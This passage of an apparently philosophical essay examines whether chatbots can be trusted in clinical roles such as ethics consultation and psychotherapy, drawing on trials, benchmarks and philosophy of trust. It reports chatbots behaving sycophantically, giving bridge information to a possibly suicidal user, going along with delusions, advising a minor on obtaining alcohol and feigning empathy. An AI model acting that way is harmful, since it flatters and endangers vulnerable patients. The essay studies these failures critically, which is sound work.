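Unlike the programs that Byrnes and Robinson criticise, a chatbot can put such a reason into words, so their argument would fail against one that pointed out the problem of repeated force. Experiments on faithful explanations have shown that the reason a chatbot gives may not be what produced its recommendation. This matters less here than in a diagnosis, because the nurses can check how often the boy needs the drugs and judge the argument on its merits.

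They have more cause to worry that the chatbot would argue just as well for the other side. If a nurse's question suggests that she favours force, a sycophantic chatbot may emphasise the danger to the boy's life and leave out the problem of using force every day. She could guard against this by asking for the best case for each option, without revealing her own view. But someone who needs advice may not notice what both arguments leave out. The ethicist could also question the nurses and the doctor to find out what they had not thought to mention, and the hospital could ask her to defend her advice later.

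One reply is that people already find AI moral advice at least as good as an expert's. Soffer and colleagues (2024) cite research in which people rated models' ethical guidance as virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy, sometimes more so than human guidance. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethicist who writes a column for *The New York Times*.

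This is evidence against the claim that a chatbot's reasons are obviously empty or mechanical. If they were, readers would presumably prefer the columnist's. But the readers were judging advice on other people's everyday problems, and they didn't have to act on it or defend it. Raters can also reward flattery, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. The boy's nurses needed reasons that would still make sense when his family questioned them, and high ratings would not have helped with that.

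## Can a chatbot do a therapist's work without understanding the patient?

The nurses who looked after the boy with HIV could judge an argument regardless of who had made it, but therapy is harder to separate from the person who provides it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died in the spring, that she hasn't cried, and that she now works every weekend. The chatbot asks whether he used to phone her at weekends. He did, and she realises that she has been working to avoid the silence. A therapist might have asked the same question, but would probably also have known what it is like to miss someone.

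### Neither a tool nor an agent

In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (2022), Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel argue that a therapy chatbot is not a full agent, because it has no consciousness, mental states or intentions. But they also consider it more than a tool. Unlike a workbook, it converses, seems to build a relationship and imitates empathy, and this changes how people respond to it.

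In their view, the chatbot only simulates a therapeutic conversation, which creates "an illusion that more can happen in the conversation than is possible". They think a chatbot can't help a patient gain new insight into herself, as a human therapist can. A patient who expects this from a chatbot has a false belief about her own treatment, which conflicts with the values of psychotherapy. They would therefore restrict chatbots to specific functions. Sedlakova's *Ethical and Epistemic Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* describes the possible roles as a spectrum between a tool and a human agent.

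The argument is weakest where it infers what a patient can't achieve from what a chatbot lacks, because something without mental states might still prompt a new thought in someone who has them. Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Therapeutic conversational artificial intelligence and the acquisition of self-understanding*, agree that the chatbots of the time were not digital therapists, but think that gaining self-understanding from one is more complicated than Sedlakova and Trachsel suggest. Their *Waiting for a digital therapist* treats the lack of a human relationship as a challenge for AI therapy, not an insurmountable obstacle. They also doubted that existing chatbots were agents, because they could do so little. That reason is weaker now that chatbots can search the web and use other software, but the argument from consciousness is unaffected.

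De Proost and Pozzi (2023), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, have a different worry, that chatbots could contribute to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to someone as a knower. The grieving woman would suffer one form of it if a chatbot classified her as mildly stressed and a clinician believed the chatbot over her. She might eventually stop telling anyone how she felt. Another form affects people who lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience, like women who had postpartum depression before there was a name for it. De Proost and Pozzi fear that chatbots would make this worse, because a patient's experience has to fit the categories already in the system.

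This second fear applied most to chatbots that chose from scripted replies. A language model can develop a patient's own metaphor, but it may still treat an unusual experience as a common one, especially if people like the patient rarely appear in its training text. The first fear applies to both kinds of chatbot because it depends on whom the clinician believes.

### The chatbot as a fictional character

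*Human-Like Epistemic Trust?* (Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways of thinking about therapy chatbots. One separates a chatbot's real abilities from its simulated ones, and the other starts from the relationship people have with it. On the first view, the sympathy a chatbot offers a grieving woman isn't real, but that doesn't explain why it comforts her. The second takes her comfort seriously but makes it easy to forget that nobody is sympathising. The paper tries to combine the strengths of both by treating the chatbot as a fictional character. In the University of Zurich's *DSI Insights* (2025), Sedlakova argues that users should know the empathy is simulated, and that chatbots should complement therapy, not replace it.

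Other philosophers have similar ideas. Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of make-believe. This is meant to solve a puzzle: widely accepted theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, yet trusting it is sometimes more rational than trusting a person. Sweeney (2026), in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, proposes a "fictional dualism", which distinguishes the machine from the character people imagine when they use it.

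The comparison with fiction explains quite a lot, since a reader can cry over a character in a novel without believing that she exists, and can learn something about his own marriage from her. But a character in a novel doesn't respond to the reader's problems. If a chatbot playing a kindly therapist tells the grieving woman to stop taking her antidepressants, the advice is real even though the kindness is part of the fiction. She has to know which sentences to take literally and remember this through months of conversation, perhaps while very distressed.

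### Learning about oneself from another person

Therapists often tell a patient things she would rather not hear about herself. To learn from them, she needs what psychologists call epistemic trust, a readiness to accept what another person says because that person seems genuine and reliable. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) argue that psychotherapy works mainly by building this trust.

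On their account, people are normally wary of what others tell them, which stops them from changing their view of the world too easily. Those who have had bad experiences with others are often much warier. When a therapist shows that she has understood a patient's story, he takes this as a sign that she is trustworthy and cares about him, and he becomes more open to what she says. This helps him get better at "mentalizing", or understanding his own and other people's behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. He then uses this ability with family and friends, and the improvement lasts if they respond well enough.

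Yirmiya and Fonagy think this process needs a mind on the other side for three reasons. A therapist's attention to her patients is evidence of commitment because her time and energy are limited, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by attending to them. Patients also practise mentalizing by wondering what the therapist thinks of them, and they would gain little from wondering this about a machine. Finally, therapists sometimes misunderstand patients, and the two then repair the relationship, which many therapists regard as an important cause of change.

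A patient gets some practice at repairing a misunderstanding when she tells a chatbot that it has misunderstood her and it apologises and does better. But she gets no practice with someone who might be hurt or disagree with her, and a sycophantic chatbot makes the repair far too easy.

Yirmiya and Fonagy also emphasise bodily signals. They describe a study in which trained observers saw no difference in behaviour between mothers under stress and other mothers, yet the stressed mothers' babies became more distressed. If adults are nearly as sensitive, a therapist in the same room may convey things that text can't. However, human therapists who work by text have the same limitation, so this is more an argument for meeting in person than for requiring a therapist to have a mind.

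They concede that talking to an imagined mind may exercise a patient's "mentalizing muscles", and that only research can show whether this is enough. The evidence for their account of human therapy is also preliminary. The best test would be whether people who improved with a chatbot also got on better with the people in their lives.

*Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026) accepts that epistemic trust in a chatbot is inappropriate, but points out that patients will treat its statements as reasons anyway. Lange recommends that patients give each statement only as much weight as the chatbot's demonstrated reliability in that context justifies. The grieving woman can check a suggestion about weekends against her own memory. She should be more careful with "you never forgave your father" and not accept it just because the chatbot said it, since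 therapy is meant to strengthen her own judgement. Lange doubts that people can keep this up, because the longer they talk to a chatbot, the more human it seems to them.

### Insight without a second subject

Some philosophers think that a patient needs emotional support and encouragement to reflect, and that these don't have to come from another subject. Hartford and Stein (2024) find this view compelling in *The Machine Speaks*. Its defenders say that requiring a second subject rules chatbots out by definition. Whether or not the chatbot has an inner life, what the grieving woman learned about her weekends is true, and she can test it by taking a weekend off.

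This is a good argument that insight doesn't require experience or commitment, but some kind of understanding is still necessary. ELIZA could have asked her to say more about her family, but it could not have connected her father, the phone calls and the weekends. To ask such questions reliably, a system has to keep track of her situation and work out what might explain her behaviour. On an ability-based account, a system that can do this understands the patient to some degree.

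Defenders of chatbots also point out that human therapists regularly fail to help people understand themselves. This shows that having a mind isn't enough to be a good therapist, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

The shortage of therapists is a stronger practical argument. Franke Föyen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 70% of people with mental illness lack adequate care. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the development of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, says in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that nothing can replace in-person care but that there are far too few providers. For someone with no therapist, a chatbot only has to be better than the alternatives she has. But *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some ethicists worry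 health services will use chatbots as a reason to cut human care, which would make the shortage worse.

The German medical website DocCheck describes a March 2026 survey of about 2,500 people aged 16 to 39. About 75% of those with a diagnosis of depression said talking to AI made them feel stronger. Among participants already in psychotherapy, 65% rated these conversations as at least as good as contact with their therapist. These answers are evidence that people value chatbots, but a person can feel stronger after a conversation without recovering from depression.

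### What the trials found

Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, called Therabot. They had trained it on therapy dialogues that experts had prepared using a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the trial had 210 participants with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

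Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users diagnosed with depression. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues found that depression scores fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a worthwhile benefit, but people on the waiting list still improved about two fifths as much as those who used the chatbot.

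Participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. But no group in the trial saw a human therapist, so the trial could not show that Therabot worked as well as one. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show what helped. It might have been the CBT exercises, the apparent empathy, or simply having something to talk to every day.

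Staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, which is safer than what most people use at home.

In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a structured therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and a control group. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the control group, but there were no significant effects on other outcomes, including anxiety, and no significant difference between the two chatbots. A specialised therapeutic design may therefore add less than expected, but this was a feasibility trial, and a larger one might find a difference.

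Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* by Limbic, a company that sells mental health AI. Each of 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety had one text session with a language model, the same model with Limbic's "cognitive layer" added, or one of six licensed therapists. Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated the transcripts, and the model with the added layer scored highest. This is impressive evidence of skill in a single session. But the evaluators judged how well each session followed good practice, not whether the patient recovered, and therapists who normally see their patients may have been at a disadvantage in text.

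Research on AI-guided therapy in general has similar limits. The review *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) concludes that studies are often short and rely on patients' own reports, so it is unclear how long the benefits last.

The Therabot results make it unlikely that patients need to be talking to a human to get some relief from symptoms, since the participants knew they were using a chatbot. But the results don't show whether the chatbot's grasp of each patient's situation contributed to that relief. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same exercises but only half of them replies that fit what they had said.

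### Why chatbots fail as therapists

A dangerous reply may come from a model that can't recognise the danger, from training that rewards agreement, or from product instructions that don't mention that the user is a patient. Testing whether the same model can identify a possible risk to the person when given the conversation to assess can help narrow down the cause. If it identifies the risk, it had the ability to recognise it but didn't use that ability in the original reply, so better training or product design might fix the problem.

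Moore, Grabb and colleagues, a team led by Stanford researchers, published *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* in 2025. They gave language models short descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked questions such as how willing the models would be to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression, which probably reflects attitudes in their training text. This stigma is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the conditions, since a doctor can know a great deal about schizophrenia and still be prejudiced against people who have it.

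The researchers also tested replies to patients in danger. In one message, a person says he has just lost his job and asks about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then gave him the information. A therapist would see that the two sentences together might indicate a risk of suicide. On an ability-based account, a model that misses this connection has failed to understand, unless it can make the connection when asked. Other models went along with delusions. The researchers attributed this to sycophancy, which suggests that training is the cause.

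In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (2026), Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues tested an avatar running on GPT-4o, already an old model by then. Two psychotherapists each acted out 12 scripted scenarios about suicidality or substance abuse, and two others rated the avatar's replies. In 7 of the 24 conversations (29%), at least one reply was "critical", for instance because it offered too little help or missed a risk. In 3 of the 24 (12.5%), a reply was "highly critical". With so few conversations, the true share containing a critical reply could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The raters gave identical scores in only 13 of 60 cases.

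The worst replies came when a tester claimed to be underage and asked about getting alcohol for a birthday. The avatar suggested that the parents could buy it, and later that an 18-year-old sister could. GPT-4o could almost certainly have explained the risks of underage drinking, so these replies look more like a trained tendency to agree than a lack of knowledge.

The avatar handled a question about where to get propofol, an anaesthetic, more sensibly. It said that the drug was dangerous outside medical settings and recommended a doctor or pharmacist. The reply still got low marks because it didn't consider that the person might be in crisis or offer any help. A warning may be enough for a curious stranger, but a therapist would want to know why a patient was asking. Developers could instruct a therapy product to ask, so this may be largely a design failure.

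The two therapists who talked to the avatar reported no risky or harmful information in any conversation, but the raters, who only assessed the replies, disagreed. If licensed psychotherapists can miss such problems while taking part in a conversation, we can hardly expect patients to notice them.

Practitioners have also found less dramatic problems. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar and colleagues worked for 18 months with three licensed psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors. They examined 137 counselling sessions with language models and identified 15 kinds of ethical violation. Some models gave generic advice that ignored a person's circumstances. They may have failed to understand the person, or only lacked a prompt to ask about those circumstances. Some dominated the conversation, which better training could reduce.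 The researchers also objected to "deceptive empathy", in which phrases like "I understand" suggest a connection that isn't there. Developers can reword such phrases without affecting how much the model understands.

An older case shows how much the setting matters. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues recount that the US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot Tessa offline after it gave weight loss tips to people with eating disorders. Similar tips might be harmless on a general health website, but the association had offered Tessa to people for whom they were dangerous. The product therefore failed, regardless of what the software understood.

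Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that 52 of 101 articles on the ethics of therapy chatbots discussed safety, but only 11 used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews. This makes it hard to estimate how often serious harm occurs. Rolvien and colleagues mention media reports of people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and rightly note that these reports don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. Yirmiya and Fonagy mention people who developed delusions after prolonged and intense use. They are especially concerned about survivors of trauma, who may be deeply mistrustful and yet too ready to believe a source that seems to understand them.

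### Does empathy require feeling?

Empathy can mean recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, or caring enough to make an effort for them. Yirmiya and Fonagy accept that chatbots can simulate the first well, but think chatbots lack the other two. They call the result "pseudoempathy".

Sharing a patient's feelings in the moment can't be essential to a therapist's work, because a therapist at the end of a long day may feel very little and still listen carefully and say the right thing. Most people would call her empathetic, partly because she makes an effort despite being tired. Hartford and Stein argue that effort can both show care and create it, as when a husband looks after his wife through a long illness and comes to love her more deeply. They also note that remembering a friend's birthday meant more before Facebook sent automatic reminders. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's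 endless patience is not a sign that it cares.

Some people want another person to make the effort of responding. Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which people in emotionally difficult situations were willing to wait much longer for a human reply than for an immediate one from AI. This is better evidence than a rating because choosing to wait means giving up an immediate reply. Other people prefer a machine because they are afraid of being judged. The absence of another mind may therefore help someone too ashamed to talk to a therapist, though it may be a drawback for someone who wants company in her grief.

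Hartford and Stein also discuss Andrew McStay's view that definitions of empathy broad enough to include chatbots could be dangerous, particularly because they leave out moral responsibility. If the grieving woman wrote that she couldn't go on and then stopped replying, a good therapist would try to reach her. This duty doesn't depend on what the therapist feels. A company could have staff follow up such messages, as the Therabot researchers did, but the responsibility would then belong to the company and its staff.

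### Helped but mistaken

Suppose the grieving woman gets better and believes that the chatbot understood her. She may well be right if she means that it understood, in a functional sense, how her weekends were connected with her father's calls. But if she thinks it was sorry about his death or worried about her between conversations, she is almost certainly wrong.

Sedlakova and Trachsel would say that such a mistake matters even if she feels better. It can affect what she tells the chatbot, how much she pays for it and whether she looks for human company instead. She also went into therapy partly to understand her life, and she now misunderstands one of her relationships. Her recovery doesn't make the deception harmless. A doctor who secretly gives a patient a placebo likewise denies her an informed choice, even if the placebo works.

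But patients can also be mistaken about human therapists. A patient may believe that her therapist often thinks about her at weekends, when he rarely does. He hasn't wronged her if he did nothing to encourage the belief. Similarly, a company is much more open to blame if its chatbot says "I've been thinking about you" than if a patient imagines this despite clear and repeated reminders. One disclaimer on the first screen is not enough if everything after it suggests the opposite.

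Companies have a reason to encourage the mistaken belief that a chatbot cares about its users. According to research that Yirmiya and Fonagy cite, people who were led to think an AI was benevolent trusted it more and were more satisfied with it than people who were led to think it was manipulative or had no intentions. Researchers could test whether the belief also helps patients recover by comparing a chatbot that says "I feel your pain" with one that is equally attentive but never claims to have feelings. If patients did equally well with both, the claim would have no therapeutic justification.

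If patients did better with a chatbot that spoke as if it had feelings, developers would face a conflict between helping patients and being honest with them. As a partial solution, a patient could agree in advance to talk to a fictional character who speaks this way. She would not be deceived as long as she remembered the agreement. But a patient with delusions may be unable to make such an agreement, or to keep it in mind when the character says that it cares.

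## Must a system understand in order to be trusted in a clinical role?

A patient can use advice from a chatbot without believing the chatbot cares about her, just as she can use a thermometer. Whether that is enough for a clinical role depends partly on how relying on something differs from trusting someone.

### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that to trust someone is to rely on her good will, which is why people can feel betrayed by those they trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, in her example, relied only on his regular habits, which they used as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

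Trusting someone also usually means giving them some discretion. In Baier's example, a babysitter may decide many things for a child but oversteps if she paints the nursery purple, even if she means well.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies the distinction between reliance and trust to medicine. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her. A man in pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years.

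Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Karen Jones thinks a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley thinks trust means relying on someone to keep a commitment, and Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will. On all these views, it makes sense to trust only something that can have motives or make commitments. This suggests an argument against giving chatbots clinical roles:

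1. Advising patients, counselling on ethical dilemmas, speaking for patients who cannot speak, and psychotherapy all call for trust.
2. It is appropriate to trust only a party that can grasp reasons and respond to them, including the reason that someone is counting on it.
3. Chatbots cannot do this.
4. Therefore chatbots should not hold these roles.

Hatherley argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that patients who depend on them instead of clinicians may lose something valuable.

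### Do these roles call for trust?

Patients are vulnerable and often can't check what a doctor tells them. Hatherley adds that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow treatment. But these benefits come from the patient's attitude, so a chatbot could produce them without deserving trust. Some people already tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

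Some machines also do jobs that used to require trust. A shopkeeper has to trust a night watchman, who could rob the shop, but only has to rely on a burglar alarm. A role may therefore require trust when a person fills it but not when a machine does, and the woman with the sudden headache may need only a correct answer from the system.

The comparison with an alarm is weaker when the role involves discretion. Someone who speaks for an unconscious patient, for example, has to decide which of her past remarks still matter, and she can't object. The company that makes a chatbot also has motives, even if the chatbot doesn't. Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, warns that companies can profit by keeping people in conversation when it would be healthier for them to stop. Replacing a therapist with a chatbot therefore doesn't remove the risk of exploitation, because the patient now depends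 on the company.

### Can anyone trust a rope?

Some philosophers think people can trust things that have no mind. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust in which a person relies on something and stops asking whether it will work. A climber can trust a rope this way, and people trust the ground this way until an earthquake. Nguyen thinks this kind of trust exists alongside trust in people rather than replacing it.

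Patients can trust chatbots in Nguyen's sense. Whether they should depends largely on how reliable the chatbots are. Nguyen quotes a running manual that warns people not to trust wooden bridges. A runner with no other way across can still slow down and test each step. A climber who wonders about an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, not whether its manufacturer meant well. But a chatbot's good record may come from an earlier model that the company has since replaced.

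*Misplaced trust and distrust* (2024) reports that sceptics consider talk of trusting medical AI a category error and worry about "ethics washing". They have a point if a company calls its product "trustworthy" to suggest good will when it has shown only that the product is accurate. But their objection doesn't show that accurate products are unsafe.

### Do chatbots respond to reasons?

In 2020, when medical AI mostly meant systems for tasks such as finding eye disease in photographs, Hatherley compared trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. Unlike the sunrise, a chatbot's recommendation may change in response to what people say, such as when a patient mentions a new symptom. The models in the VALUEPRISM study also changed their ethical advice more often when researchers reversed the meaning of a case than when they only reworded it.

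Chatbots respond to bad reasons too, as when they dropped a referral because a patient with sleep apnoea didn't want one. So they do respond to reasons, but not reliably, and researchers can measure how responsive a particular model is in a particular role.

Trust may also require good will. Russell Hardin, whom Hatherley quotes, would not trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, and better performance would not change his mind. Jones was less restrictive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she held in 1996 that people can trust natural or artificial agents, but can only rely on machinery. There is no good evidence that current chatbots feel good will towards anyone.

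The argument from trust therefore depends on what "respond to reasons" means. If it means giving better advice when there is a reason to, chatbots can do it to some extent. If it means acting out of concern for the patient, they probably can't, but it is doubtful that every clinical role requires such concern. A person with a headache doesn't need her adviser to care about her, though someone who goes to therapy to be understood by another person may reasonably want a therapist who does.

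Even if a chatbot can't deserve trust, a trustworthy doctor can use one. The argument supports keeping chatbots from holding certain roles alone, but not banning them from clinics.

### When reliability is enough

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies to Hatherley with a "so what" objection. He argues that patients mostly care about whether a system is accurate and consistent, and compares criticising medical AI for being untrustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He thinks that if a system consistently does better than doctors, all things considered, doctors ought to follow it.

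A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is the best evidence for this view. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

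The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening had missed them and before the next one was due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These let them calculate sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the higher sensitivity did not come from recalling more healthy women. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

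The benefit to the women is less certain than the sensitivity figures suggest. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combined with the sensitivity figures, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer appearing later. Earlier treatment may have helped some of these women, but other cancers might have grown too slowly to do harm.

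Still, the result is impressive, and nobody had to show that the software understood cancer to achieve it. A hospital that refused to use the software without such evidence would find fewer cancers and give its radiologists more work.

### Roles without an answer key

The Swedish researchers could measure reliability because they eventually learned, for nearly every woman, whether she had cancer. A tissue sample could confirm a suspected cancer, and a missed cancer could show up within two years. The software also did the same narrow task each time, on the same kind of image.

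Researchers can measure how reliably a chatbot tells people with headaches where to seek care, but only if someone follows the patients up. Doctors can usually find out whether there was a brain bleed, so researchers could run a large trial. Outside a trial, the company that runs the chatbot may never learn that a patient stayed at home and died.

Psychotherapy provides partial feedback. Researchers can measure whether a patient's depression improves, as they did in the trial of Therabot, but they can't as easily measure whether she understands her own life better or has become too dependent on the chatbot.

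Advice about ethical dilemmas is even harder to check, because later events don't show whether it was right and ethicists may disagree about it. Even when the advice depends on a fact, such as what a patient who can no longer speak once wanted, often nobody can discover that fact.

This makes Mainz's standard hard to apply, since nobody can say that a system "performs consistently better" without a way to tell better from worse. The people involved have to judge the reasons for each recommendation instead. A system that understands the reasons is more likely to offer good ones, though this does not prove that a chatbot needs to understand in order to give ethical advice.

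### Cases nobody tested

A test shows how well a system does on cases like those in the test. Suppose advice about a headache could depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the pain was sudden and whether the patient is pregnant. Those facts can combine in 2²⁰ (more than a million) ways, so a test with 10,000 different cases would cover less than 1% of the combinations.

Many of these combinations never occur, and most facts make no difference to a given case. But to know which facts matter, an adviser has to know how each affects the danger. Chen and colleagues describe James Woodward's view that understanding is based on the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A system that can answer such questions about headaches could handle a new combination of familiar facts, while one that depends on resemblance to common cases might not.

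Understanding is therefore useful in practice because it makes a system's success on tested cases better evidence of how it will perform on untested ones. For example, EQUATION, the program that calculates how far objects fall, can give distances for times that nobody measured.

But EQUATION would be badly wrong about a feather, and would give that answer in the same way as any other. An adviser that understands most of a subject can be dangerous if it doesn't recognise where its understanding stops.

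### Knowing when one does not know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether language models recognise gaps in their knowledge, using 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health. Most tests give zero marks both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer, which encourages guessing. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess scores an average of 0.2 marks and declining scores nothing. AA-Omniscience subtracts a mark for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses an average of 0.6 marks.

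The test's publisher, Artificial Analysis, also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which is in effect a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks only Claude Fable 5.2 above it for factual knowledge.

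Fable 5.2's published scores show why knowledge and guessing need separate measures. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore guessed on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right (12 out of every 21). About 13% of its definite answers were wrong (12 out of every 91). If it had had the same knowledge but guessed on only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, about 1% of its definite answers would have been wrong.

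A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows what it doesn't know, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%. A program that declined every question would score 0% and be useless. A model also has to answer the questions it would get right and decline only the others.

Developers can reduce guessing quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis removed some of the easier questions between the two measurements.

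These are short factual questions, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better on them. A clinical adviser also has to notice when it is missing information about the patient, and ask for it. Even with thorough medical knowledge of haemorrhages, it has to ask this patient whether her headache came on suddenly if nobody has told it.

### Can a human supervisor make up for it?

If a chatbot doesn't understand a case well enough, a clinician who does could check its advice. In the Swedish trial, for example, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. However, people who supervise machines often miss the machines' mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias.

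In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. An obvious explanation is that many radiologists followed the wrong suggestions, though some of the mammograms may have been harder than others.

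Nguyen's account of trust helps explain why. A supervisor who has seen a system give a thousand good answers naturally stops questioning it. She then trusts it in Nguyen's sense and is no longer supervising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite attitude, that of people who monitor and constrain others and may rely on them but don't trust them. A good supervisor has to maintain that attitude for years toward a system that is nearly always right.

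Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. But if AI caused it, the doctors had become worse at noticing what the software might miss.

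Clinicians can also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 could provide useful information that the doctors failed to get or didn't accept, as did members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

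A simple calculation shows how these errors combine. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10% of cases. If a doctor catches four fifths of its mistakes and never rejects correct advice, only 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If she catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct advice, the figure is:

(0.10 × 0.5) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095

At 9.5%, the doctor has hardly improved on the chatbot. (These rates are invented.) A hospital therefore needs to test the doctor and the chatbot together, as the Swedish researchers did with radiologists and their software. It can also ask the doctor to record her own opinion before she sees the chatbot's, though this takes time.

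The chatbots people use at home may have far too many conversations to supervise. Neacșu cites OpenAI's estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among about 900 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.35 million people. If one trained worker could follow up with 100 of them a week, OpenAI would need 13,500 workers.

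### Who answers for the harm?

If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient and she dies, Hatherley says, it would be misguided to blame the system. People would hold its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. He takes this as another reason why AI can't be trusted, since trusting a machine, unlike trusting a clinician, places no obligation on it.

Mainz denies that trust by itself creates obligations. In his example, a patient needs a blood transfusion from his daughter to survive surgery. He refuses it for religious reasons and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife, who is an atheist. The doctor keeps quiet and the patient dies. Mainz thinks it implausible that the patient's trust gave the doctor a moral duty to keep the secret. Many doctors would disagree, because they consider confidentiality a moral duty as well as a legal one.

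But that duty need not come from trust. An emergency doctor owes proper care to an unconscious stranger who has never had a chance to trust her, because her obligations come with the role. This makes accountability harder for a chatbot. Even if patients never trusted it, someone would still have to take on the duties that come with the role.

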